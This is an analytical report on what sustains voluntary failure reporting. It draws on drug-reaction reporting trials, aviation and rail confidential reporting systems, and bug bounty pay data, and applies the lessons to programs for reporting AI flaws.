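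Among doctors who received the visits, reporting rose from 7.6 to 100.2 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, according to the summary by Kronenfeld and colleagues, while the control group went from 11.3 to 14.5. In the first four months, the visited doctors reported at nearly 28 times the rate expected without the visits. The effect then shrank but remained statistically significant for a year. The multiple of 28 looks so large because the starting rate was very low. Even after the visits, there was only about one report a year for every ten doctors.

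Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, tried a similar program in north-western Spain, where doctors already reported more. Among the 2,120 doctors in the treated areas, reports per 1,000 doctors a year rose from 28.1 to 51.7 in the first four months, then fell back to 27.4 in the next four. More than a year of sessions in six hospitals and 138 primary care centres produced about 17 more reports than expected at the baseline rate.

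*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled the Portuguese and Spanish trials by time since the teaching ended. The table also shows the Spanish trial separately. Each number compares treated staff with controls, so 1 means no difference, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Program | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
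|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 17.0 (11.6–25.1) | 4.0 (2.5–6.6) | 3.5 (2.2–5.7) | 3.1 (1.3–7.5) |
| Telephone calls | 4.3 (2.0–9.3) | 1.7 (0.7–3.9) | 2.5 (0.9–6.6) | 0.7 (0.3–1.8) |
| Group sessions with printed material | 8.5 (0.8–88.1) | 3.1 (0.9–11.2) | 4.0 (2.3–6.9) | 7.3 (2.3–24.0) |
| Spanish trial alone | 2.3 (1.5–3.7) | 1.0 (0.6–1.8) | not followed | not followed |

The effect of workshops fell by about three quarters between the fourth and eighth months and then levelled off. Most doctors may have responded briefly while a few formed a lasting habit, which would fit the split between one-time and persistent contributors in bounty programs. Alternatively, doctors may have first reported a backlog of cases they remembered.

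The third row probably shows a recovery only because the Spanish trial, where the effect vanished, stopped after eight months and so could not lower the later figures. The intervals in the first three rows are probably too narrow, because the reviewers seem to have used raw counts of reports even though the trials randomised whole groups of hospitals. All the workshop trials took place in the same 15 groups in Portugal. Shalviri and colleagues are more pessimistic about the same body of work and write that almost all the studies found effects lasting no more than six months.

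Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly chose one of three Israeli hospitals to receive five months of frequent reminders through lectures, posters, twice-weekly visits and text messages. The odds of reporting there were 74 times those in the other two hospitals. Over the nine months after the reminders stopped, reports fell almost to their original level.

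Most of that 74-fold difference reflects a new place to report. The wards in the chosen hospital had paper binders, and 285 of its 288 reports went into them. The hospital sent the other three through the health ministry's website, which was open to all three hospitals, while the other two hospitals sent 48 that way. The program therefore shows that people will use a binder on the ward when somebody keeps reminding them, but there is no sign that it increased reporting to the ministry.

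Kronenfeld and colleagues ran the program in the children's division that had reported nothing for a year. For three months in 2016, its 131 doctors and nurses got a lecture, forms, weekly text messages and humorous e-mails about the latest cases. They sent 46 reports during the program, 20 in the following six months, and none in the six months after that. There was no control group, but it is hard to attribute the rise from zero and the return to zero to anything other than the program.

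Forgetting what they had learned does not explain why staff at the treated hospital in the three-hospital study stopped reporting. They answered a second questionnaire at the end, when their reporting had already collapsed, and still gave weaker excuses for not reporting than at the start. They had also improved more than staff at the other hospitals. Losing access to a form does not explain the decline either, because the binders were still in use during those nine months. Kronenfeld and colleagues describe an older trial with the same pattern. Reports rose about fivefold while doctors got spoken reminders and a card in every patient's chart, then dropped quickly once the reminders ended, though the cards stayed.

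Nobody was asking for reports any more. The simple decision model leaves out the effect of being asked, because it assumes that people weigh up each failure they see. A busy doctor may not think about reporting until a reminder prompts her. Lack of replies may have discouraged reporting too. The trials cannot separate these two explanations, but a developer could do so by sending reminders. People who have merely stopped thinking about reporting should start again, while those who have concluded that it is useless should ignore the reminder.

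Repeating a program seems to work, though less well than the first time. The Portuguese researchers later randomised the four treated groups of hospitals again, two to workshops and two to telephone calls of three to eight minutes. Doctors in the workshop areas reported at about four times the rate of controls, compared with ten times in the original trial. Those in the telephone areas reported at the same rate as controls. The areas had different reporting rates beforehand, so the comparison is rough.

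Permanent prompts may sustain reporting better than one-off lessons. In Catalonia, the regional centre posted a bulletin with a reporting card to about 30,000 physicians every quarter for years, and later put cards into prescription pads. Portuguese hospitals added a link to the reporting form in their electronic patient records. Shalviri and colleagues pooled the two studies and found about 1.95 times the expected number of reports after one year and 1.8 times after two. Neither study had controls, and the cards left in patients' charts in the older trial did not sustain reporting, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

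AI products can give such prompts at almost no cost. A chatbot could ask whether an answer was wrong when the user rephrases a question for the third time, a moment when a lecturer could not be there to prompt them. The medical trials do not show how long people would tolerate this, because the programs with the most frequent reminders ran for three to five months. People may soon start dismissing a prompt that appears every day.

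### The Cochrane review and the missing count of false reports

The review by Shalviri and colleagues is the fullest summary of these trials. It covers 15 studies, eight of them randomised, with about 62,000 participants. Its main result, from five trials, is that staff who got an education session, a reminder card and a report form sent 3.00 times as many reports as those who did not (95% interval 1.53 to 5.90). That would raise a typical rate of 80 reports per 1,000 practitioners a year to 240.

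The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as low, so the true effect could be quite different. The trials' results varied widely, some groups differed before the teaching began, and four of the five trials took place in the same part of Portugal. The reviewers rate the certainty as very low for letters (1.28 times, interval 0.42 to 3.91) and for financial incentives. One randomised study found about twice as many reports when hospitals added questions about side effects to a discharge form that doctors already had to fill in. This suggests putting the question inside a task people are already doing, which is easier for an AI product than for a hospital.

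None of the seven comparisons in the review tests the effect of replying to the person who reported. The tripling therefore shows that organisations can get more people to report, but not whether those people will report again. The evidence on replies is still the trial with 115 Swedish doctors, which is on neither the review's list of included studies nor its list of excluded ones.

The reviewers also looked for how many false reports each program produced, but no study had counted them. They are particularly worried about bonuses and fines, because doctors who want the bonus or fear the fine may report reactions they do not believe in.

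Their other figures are a rough substitute. Reports in which the drug was probably or definitely the cause rose from 20 to 50 per 1,000 practitioners a year, but all reports rose from 80 to 240, so their share of the total fell from 25% to 21%. Reports of previously unknown reactions grew faster than the total, from 20 to 94. The figures are too uncertain to establish either change, and a report with an uncertain cause may still be useful. Taken at face value, though, education brought in more new information and a somewhat larger share of doubtful reports.

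The missing count matters more for AI, because anyone with a language model can now write a plausible flaw report in seconds, whereas a doctor needs a patient before reporting a side effect. A reminder or reward that triples the number of reports could leave the triage team with less time for each valid one, and it might then send fewer replies. Any trial of these methods in AI should therefore count valid reports, the hours spent checking the rest, and how many reporters return.

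## Immunity and confidentiality in aviation and rail reporting

None of the trials isolated the effect of protecting reporters from punishment. The best evidence comes from aviation and the railways, where people often have to admit their own mistake to report a hazard. Some of these reporting programs have run for decades, but none compared reporting against a control group, and their founders usually changed several things at once.

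The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

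The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in spring 1975. Pilots who reported their own violations were reporting them to the agency that could suspend their certificates. That August, the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive and process the reports instead. The FAA expected this to protect the identity of everyone involved and so bring in more reports, according to its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules. NASA's system opened on April 15, 1976.

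### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), on paper or online, and some airlines forward copies of reports from their own programs. The top of the form, called the ID strip, has the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the reporter's name attached.

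If a report describes a pressing hazard, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order them to do so. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

The analysts also group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone a reporter to clarify a point. Then they remove all identifying details, return the ID strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. The cleaned version can enter a public database, and excerpts appear in *CALLBACK*, a newsletter that NASA has published since 1979.

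A report to ASRS therefore starts out confidential and ends up anonymous. NASA can ask the reporter questions before it removes the name, after which there is no name to leak. According to the FAA's circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. But anonymity also prevents NASA from later telling reporters what came of their reports, and after 50 years it cannot determine from its records how many of them report again.

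Few reporters could expect to see a result from their report. From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports.

### What a pilot gains by filing

The FAA offers reporters two protections. It will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere, such as from radar or a witness. In that case the second protection applies: the FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

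- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

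Pilots can report as often as they like, but they are not guaranteed a penalty waiver each time. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, and that finding would rule out another waiver for five years. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate program.

The decision model treated possible punishment as a deterrent to reporting, but for a pilot who has broken a rule, it is more of an incentive to report. Suppose she strays from her assigned altitude and sees a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend her certificate, a loss she values at 100. She counts the effort of filing as a loss of 2, but if she meets the conditions, filing removes an expected loss of 10. She gains 8 even if she is sure nobody will act on her report. The returned ID strip is also useful to her because it proves she filed in time.

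The waiver may be why ASRS keeps receiving reports with so little individual feedback, since it benefits reporters even if they never hear back. It also makes ASRS a poor model for most AI reporting, because a user who notices a dangerous answer from a chatbot has usually done nothing wrong and has no penalty to avoid. The closest counterpart to the pilot is a tester who broke a developer's terms of use to find a flaw. A legal safe harbor could protect that tester.

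Some people report to NASA for reasons other than the waiver. Air traffic controllers, whom it does not cover, sent 266 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026. But they have similar protection through their own program, so their reports are only weak evidence of how much the waiver matters.

### What the annual counts show

NASA received about 400 reports a month when ASRS began. The annual total was 90,100 in 2014, 107,879 in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month.

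The 39% fall in reports in 2020 is poor evidence that people became less willing to report, because the pandemic grounded much of the airline industry. If flights also fell by 39%, people reported as often per flight as before. If flights fell by half, they reported about 22% more often, and if flights fell by a third, about 9% less often. Even an exact count of airline flights would not show whether willingness changed, because about a sixth of reports now come from pilots outside the airlines, whose flying may have fallen by a different amount. It is equally unclear whether the recovery by 2023 reflects more willingness to report or more flying.

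Monthly reports rose about 22-fold between the first years, in the 1970s, and 2023. US air traffic grew far less, so reports per flight must have risen. Immunity alone cannot explain this growth, because the FAA offered it from the start.

Part of the growth probably comes from new ways for reports to reach NASA. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) describes the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began in 1997 and lets employees report to their own airline. The airline, the FAA and usually a union then resolve reports through corrective action instead of discipline. By 2021, 262 operators ran 767 of these programs for pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and others. When an airline forwards copies to NASA, the ASRS count goes up even if the employee only meant to tell the airline. Online forms and a new form for drone operators have also made reporting easier.

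### Denmark before and after its 2001 law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports. By 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, as its director of quality and analysis recounted in *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). Reporters had no guarantee against prosecution even before the disclosure, which suggests that the loss of confidentiality caused the fall. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for reports to halve in two years.

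The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe this as a general pattern, in which reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential and fall or stop when court proceedings threaten to expose reporters. One of the two works they cite for the increase is about Denmark, so their statement adds less independent support than it seems to. FlightGlobal says prosecution also taught people to keep quiet in the Netherlands, where police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's airport.

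Danish air traffic controllers had not been reporting aircraft that came too close together because they feared punishment. In 2000 the head of their association explained this on prime-time television, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law. A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours is now safe from prosecution and discipline. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and breaking their confidentiality is an offence. An employer can still retrain someone who reports or remove them from duty, but only for safety reasons.

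Controllers sent 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Most of this 65-fold increase came from kinds of event that controllers had not reported before, including small deviations and technical malfunctions. The earlier 15 reports were all of aircraft coming too close together, and reports of such cases rose about threefold, to between 40 and 50.

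The increase was smaller for pilots. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives a rise of over 75% in reports about flight operations. Pilots were already filing a fair number of reports, so this is probably a better guide to what happens when a working system gains protection.

The increase also lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, with never fewer than 205 in a month. By comparison, the drug-reporting programs in hospitals often lost most of their effect within months.

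Denmark made other changes alongside immunity. The same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for failing to report, so the Danish system is not voluntary in the sense used here. The regulator gave each profession its own list of events to report. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, set up a department with six investigators and let controllers file from any computer. The investigators replied to each reporter when the report arrived and again when they finished analysing it. Each year, controllers also got two safety briefings, with replays of radar recordings where possible, and four safety letters.

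The rules also gave controllers a reason to report before somebody else did, because if a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. Any of these changes could have increased reporting even without immunity, though simply requiring reports would probably have worked poorly while people feared prosecution.

In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive that also called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Regulation 376/2014 later replaced it, and Article 13 of the regulation requires organisations to regularly tell their staff about the analysis and follow-up of events that led to preventive or corrective action. Organisations do not have to answer each reporter, so someone whose report led to no action may hear nothing. Any effect of this duty on reporting would be hard to isolate, because the regulation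 took effect across the EU at once and changed other reporting rules too.

### Reporting on US railroads

US railroads tried to copy ASRS in an industry with a long history of disciplining workers for breaking safety rules. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), their safety regulator, began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. A worker reports a close call, such as speeding or a near collision, to a neutral receiver. The receiver removes names and sends the report to a local team of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector, who look for causes and recommend fixes. NASA is now the receiver, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics also held this role during the pilots.

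*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four pilot sites for about five years each. It gives the number of reports per eligible employee, which is more informative than the ASRS totals.

| Site | Monthly reports per 100 eligible employees, early | Later | Change | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.87 | −37% | Another large safety program began |
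| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −40% | Staff changed at the neutral receiver |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | +39% | Employees came to know and trust the program |
| 4 | 3.10 on average | | No significant change | |

All four sites promised confidentiality and protection from discipline, yet reporting fell by more than a third at two of them. Employees at Site 2 may have hesitated to report because they did not know the new people handling their reports, although reporting may have recovered later. Site 1 may also have had less to report, since derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. The reasons in the table are guesses based on timing. The sites also had different rules; Site 3, for example, did not accept reports of minor derailments.

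Protection from discipline mattered more for some reports than for others. At three of the sites, 44% of 1,630 reports came from workers who had also told the railroad about the event, usually a minor violation for which a report could spare them discipline. The other 56% concerned events that the railroad would not otherwise have known about. The workers who reported those events needed confidentiality, but they had less need for protection from discipline unless managers found out some other way.

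Railroad managers have worried that immunity would make workers careless. Ranney and colleagues tested this by looking for increases in derailments and injuries. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites, though not all the declines were statistically significant. The sites made many other safety improvements, which may explain the declines, but the results are still evidence against immunity making workers much more careless.

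One federal policy sets the terms of the waiver in aviation, but NASA tells rail employees that their terms depend on their railroad's own agreement. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that the rail arrangement causes confusion. Some employees reported events that they thought the agreement covered, then faced discipline when the local team decided that it did not. The program lost credibility, and employees sent fewer reports or left out details that might identify them. New automatic train controls made this worse by revealing speeding that managers could not previously see, so railroads had to revise their agreements.

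Confidentiality slows the rail reporting program. NASA holds each report for at least 30 days so that the date does not give the reporter away, and a report can take up to 90 days to reach the local team. This delays any fix that would show employees their reports are useful. At very small railroads, managers can still sometimes guess who reported from the time of day or the type of job. Only 50% to 60% of reporters respond when NASA calls for more detail, perhaps because they distrust the process or do not recognise the number.

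These findings come mostly from focus groups and workshops, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs. NASA and the local teams said that reporting rises after a new round of outreach, as it did with reminders in the hospital trials.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) looked at a newer pilot at three terminals of a large freight railroad. Employees remained wary of the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year and had planned this one to last 12 months. The evaluators heard about this distrust from local team members and safety staff, not from ordinary employees, and only during the first nine months.

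The evaluation argues that employees trust the program more when they see that colleagues who report escape discipline and that problems get fixed. But employees who do not trust the program do not send the reports that could show it deserves trust. Buntaine and colleagues described the same kind of circular problem in Kampala. One local team tried to get around it by winning over a few employees whom the others respected.

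Disagreements about discipline have also held back the program's expansion. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, listed 23 participating railroads in August 2022. In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join, but two years later the FRA disbanded a working group on the system, saying its members had reached an impasse. In *Confidential Reporting*, Mathews (2025) blames railroad managers for insisting on punishment. This is one side's account, since Mathews runs a rail passengers' association and sat on the group. According to Mathews, the railroads feared that the system would protect "repeat offenders" but could not name any who had used such a system to escape legitimate discipline.

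### Whether immunity explains the results

A common reading of this history is that people report once they no longer fear punishment. We can roughly test this by comparing the three programs, because each combined protection with different features.

| | ASRS | Danish air traffic control | C3RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Federal waiver of penalties | Immunity by law | Waiver agreed at each railroad |
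| Receiver | NASA | The employer's own investigators | NASA or a statistics agency |
| Duty to report | No | Yes, with fines | No |
| Reply to the reporter | Proof of filing | On receipt and after analysis | Proof of filing |
| Reports | Rose over decades | Rose sharply within a year | Fell at two pilot sites, rose at one, steady at one |

Reporting fell at two rail sites that kept both immunity and a neutral outside receiver, so these protections are not always enough to keep reporting up. Denmark managed without an outside receiver for its air traffic controllers. Their reports go into a locked compartment at Naviair that only the safety investigators can open, and the law punishes leaks. An outside receiver is probably most useful where reporters have no such law to rely on.

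The effect of union backing cannot be isolated, because unions helped to run C3RS and Danish controllers campaigned for their own law. Ranney and colleagues found that the better-run rail sites had workers eager to help make the fixes, and constructive ways of settling disputes. A union can also tell its members that a promise of immunity is genuine. Independent testers of AI models have no comparable body to negotiate for them or to vouch for a developer.

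Published lessons and professional duty probably also encourage people to report. *CALLBACK* had more than 740,000 views in 2023, and pilots who read it can see that NASA uses the reports it receives. Pilots and train drivers also report hazards they face in their daily work, so they gain more from a fix than most people who report AI flaws do.

Protection therefore seems nearly necessary when people must report their own mistakes, but it is not enough to keep them reporting. Danish reports halved after the 1997 disclosure, which is the clearest sign that removing protection discourages reporting. Most AI users have no mistake of their own to confess, so a promise of immunity should matter much less to them than an easy way to report and a reply.

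ASRS's ability to warn everyone at once is the feature that would carry over best to AI, because a prompt that defeats one company's safety rules may also work on other companies' models. A neutral organization receiving the reports could question the reporter, alert every affected developer and then delete the reporter's name. It would need staff who could reproduce the failure and, like NASA, would depend on others to fix it.

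A program for reporting AI failures would have to change NASA's procedure in two ways. It should pass on replies, and any payment or credit, before deleting the reporter's name, because most people who report AI failures don't get a penalty waiver as a reward. It should also drop the 30-day wait that NASA uses for railroads. A popular chatbot has far more users than a small railroad has train drivers, so the date of a report reveals much less about who sent it, and a month is a long time to leave a working attack in circulation.

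## What bounty records show about pay and repeat reporting

Aviation and rail programs protect reporters from punishment but don't pay them. Bug bounties pay, and many publish who reported what and when, so researchers can use their records to see whether more money brings more reports and how many people report again.

Google's main bounty program is the most informative case. It covers Google's web applications and, until October 2024, also covered its cloud products. Its rewards hardly changed from 2013 until July 2024, when Google raised the maximum for a single bug from $31,337 to $101,010.

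### Google's 2024 reward increase

Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. In the programs that raised their rewards, 487 researchers found 957 bugs over the two years, or about two each. The team compared these with two Google programs whose reward tables stayed the same, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software. In those two programs, 199 researchers found 367 bugs. The team counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, merged duplicates, and left out bugs from grants and special events. They ended the study period in December 2024 because in 2025 other companies raised rewards and AI bug-finding tools became popular.

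The programs that raised rewards went from 35.4 bugs a month to 48.3, a rise of about 37%. The comparison programs rose by 11%. If the first group would have grown by 11% anyway, the higher rewards account for a rise of about 23%.

Even that much is uncertain. The team also ran a discontinuity test, which fits one trend to the months before July and another to the months after, and checks for a jump between them. The jump was not statistically significant for bugs overall. It was significant for top-tier bugs, meaning those in Google's most sensitive domains or with global impact, which rose by 3.00 a month (p = 0.028). The test could miss a real effect, because a hard bug can take months to find and the extra effort may not show up in July.

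Google's cloud products had supplied about 40% of the program's bugs, and in October 2024 Google gave them a separate bounty program, whose launch may have attracted people by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier bugs and unusually good reports still did. That December, Google also offered a large grant to some of its best researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting, so the total might otherwise have risen. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that higher rewards brought in more high-value bugs, but weak evidence that they brought in more bugs altogether.

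### How strongly reports followed pay

Google's reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as "high merit". The number of bugs with this mark rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, an increase of 211%, while the average reward for them rose by 157%. Dividing the first increase by the second gives an elasticity of 1.34, so each 1% of extra pay went with about 1.3% more of these bugs.

The results for other kinds of bug are very different. Another version of the paper gives somewhat different estimates, which the table shows with their 95% intervals.

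| Kind of bug | Elasticity | In another version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 7.24 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |
| High merit | 1.34 | 2.16 (0.70–9.00) |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.26 (0.08–0.65) |
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. The top-tier estimate compares about six bugs in 18 months with about 20 in the next six months. The high-merit estimate compares 27 with 28, or 27 with 34 in the other version.

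Percentages also exaggerate growth from a base near zero. Top-tier bugs rose by 900% while the average reward for them rose by 124%. Using logarithms, which are less sensitive to a small starting number, lowers the elasticity from 7.24 to about 2.9. This is still high, but part of it could come from relabelling, because Google redrew the columns of its reward table in July 2024 and the new "Tier 0" column does not match any old one exactly. The high-merit label does not depend on those columns, so I put more weight on that estimate.

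These calculations use the average amount Google paid per bug, which depends on what people find as well as on the posted price. The average payment rose by 76% in the comparison programs, from $1,783 to $3,142, although their reward tables had not changed. Some of the 177% rise in the programs with higher rewards may also be due to better bugs. If so, the response to posted prices was stronger than the 0.21 estimate.

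The way Google set its rewards probably explains the contrast between top-tier and high-severity bugs. A bug's tier describes its target, and its severity describes how much damage an attack can do. Google paid the most for bugs in the most sensitive targets, and researchers seem to have moved to those targets without finding flaws that were much more severe. An AI developer should expect researchers to respond the same way, and should pay the most for the kinds of failure it most wants them to look for.

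Google received more valuable bugs after it raised rewards, but its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward. Each additional bug therefore cost about $11,500, compared with an average of $1,500 before the increase. The additional cost was this high because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway.

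### Who responded to the higher rewards

People who had already reported to the program, whom Wang and colleagues call veterans, found fewer bugs in total after the top rewards roughly tripled than before. Some people always leave, and the drop was about as large as in earlier six-month periods. The increase therefore did not visibly slow the loss of existing reporters. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring retention.

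The increase did change what veterans worked on. They found a larger number of top-tier and high-merit bugs than before. Someone who spends two months on one hard bug may be as committed as someone who reports three easy ones, so the falling total probably understates veterans' effort.

Newcomers found a larger share of the bugs than in the first half of 2024 or the second half of 2023, but the number of newcomers arriving each month did not rise. Most newcomers never find a bug that Google accepts, and the number who found one within six months grew only slightly. The extra bugs came from a small group of very productive people. Few had moved from Google's other programs, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Google attracted them from competitors. If so, other companies lost some of what Google gained. If every AI developer raised its bounties at once, each would probably gain less than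 Google did.

The effect on valuable bugs may not have lasted. The total number of bugs and the number of newcomers kept growing until the data end in September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers had already found many of the hard bugs in late 2024. Higher rewards elsewhere may also have drawn the best researchers away, while AI tools made it easier for beginners to find bugs. Comparing with the other programs doesn't resolve this, because Google added AI products to one of them in 2025.

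### The HackerOne estimate

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that the elasticity of reporting with respect to pay was 0.1 to 0.2, and concluded that bounty hunters work largely for reasons other than money. They used records from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for many companies, including more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. All the programs paid cash and had started by invitation only.

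Their model predicts how many valid reports a program receives in a month from the logarithm of its bounty, its age and other features. The main estimates imply that a 1% higher bounty goes with about 0.007 or 0.008 more reports a month, which is just under 0.2% of the four that the median program received. The same increase would be a smaller percentage for a busier program, so the published elasticity applies only to programs that receive about four reports a month.

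The HackerOne figure agrees quite well with Google's 0.21 for all bugs. Calculated with logarithms, Google's figure would be about 0.31, which is somewhat higher but still means reports grew much more slowly than pay. The two studies seem to conflict only if we compare the HackerOne figure with Google's estimates for top-tier or high-merit bugs.

Sridhar and Ng could not make separate estimates for valuable bugs because they had no reliable measure of severity. A hunter who responds to higher pay by looking for one critical bug instead of three trivial ones would lower the number of reports, so they think they probably underestimated the elasticity. HackerOne's program managers told them that beginners care least about pay and the best hunters care more, which fits what happened at Google.

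Google made one large, public change to a single set of rewards, whereas bounties on HackerOne differed among companies and over time for many reasons. For example, a company may pay more because its easy bugs are gone, which would make high pay look ineffective. HackerOne's bounties were also smaller, with a median of $367.

*An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, also found only a weak link in a simpler comparison. A program's average bounty explained about 5% of the variation in how many reports it had received. The comparison does not adjust for a program's age or size, so it adds little to the other two.

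Sridhar and Ng also examined how long companies took to resolve bugs, and found a median of 52 days. When they compared each program with itself over time, resolving bugs ten days faster was associated with about 0.35 more reports a month, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Resolution time is also a poor measure of how soon reporters get feedback, since a company can tell a reporter its decision long before it fixes the bug.

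It is mostly unknown why some programs receive more reports than others. Pay, age, industry, revenue and the other measured features explained about 4% of the variation in monthly reports. Allowing each program its own fixed baseline raised this to 39%. Differences between baselines could reflect factors such as how much software a program covers or how well it treats people, but these explanations can't be separated with this data.

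### Moving on to other programs

Bounty hunters often keep reporting bugs but switch to other programs. Maillart and colleagues used their HackerOne data to explain why this might be rational. Within one program, a person's total reward grows as k^1.40, where k is the number of bugs they have found, but the probability of finding a kth bug falls as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, so the payoff for the tenth bug is about 35% of the payoff for the first.

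Across all programs combined, the reward for the kth bug grows as k^1.24, while the probability of earning it falls as k^−1.05. The expected payoff therefore grows as k^0.19, so it is about 55% higher for the tenth bug than for the first. This means a hunter does better by spreading work over many programs than by staying with one.

The calculation leaves out the hunter's time. It also infers how hard bugs are to find from how many people went on to find more. But the data would look the same whether a hunter left because the company ignored her or because she ran out of ideas.

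Hunters may leave a program when new ones launch. In the simplest regression by Maillart and colleagues, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Young programs lost the most. The fullest version of the regression implies that the loss disappears once a program is about 16 months old, though this is a rough estimate.

Sridhar and Ng found that new programs had no statistically significant effect on reports to existing ones. They object that Maillart and colleagues may have reversed cause and effect, because companies might join HackerOne when existing programs are receiving many reports. But launches would then coincide with more reports, which would tend to hide a loss of reports to existing programs. The results more likely differ because the two studies looked at different programs. Maillart and colleagues studied public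 programs up to early 2016, when a new one opened only about every two months and probably attracted a lot of attention. Programs that began by invitation may have had a steadier group of hunters, and HackerOne was also recruiting more people.

Maillart and colleagues advise companies to put resources into recruiting new researchers rather than keeping successful ones. In their data, doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs. They argue that once someone has found the bugs their skills allow them to find, a person with different skills is more useful.

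This advice conflicts with the earlier case for keeping persistent reporters. Which is right depends on how quickly new flaws appear. If a product hardly changes, its long-time reporters will run out of flaws to find. But AI developers release new models often, and a reporter who has stopped finding flaws in one model can start again on the next. For software, Maillart and colleagues similarly recommend drawing researchers' attention to major updates. A developer could do this cheaply by writing to its past reporters whenever it releases a model.

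### Professional and occasional reporters

Every set of bounty records reviewed here shows a split between persistent and one-time reporters. Wang and colleagues distinguish "professional" from "incidental" researchers at Google. Walshe and Simpson counted almost 72,000 reports on HackerOne. The top 100 users had sent 40,690 of them, or about 57%, and the top five had sent 7,121. They also cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that more than half of the hunters on HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed, had submitted only one report.

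Hata and colleagues found that about 60% of contributors had earned only one bounty, about 7% had earned several, all from a single program, and 33% had worked for more than one program. More than four-fifths of repeat contributors had therefore worked for more than one program.

Hata and colleagues probably undercounted repeat contributors. Some programs published only a list of names, and the researchers counted each appearance on a list as one bounty. Someone who had earned ten bounties from such a program could count as a one-time contributor.

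They also found two types of active contributor. Most worked for many programs, while a smaller group concentrated on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and sometimes the code-hosting site GitHub. In a survey, four contributors of the first type said they spent at most half a day on a bug, while the three specialists mostly said several days. Seven answers are too few to establish a general difference, but it is plausible that long familiarity helps more with finding bugs in browsers than in ordinary websites.

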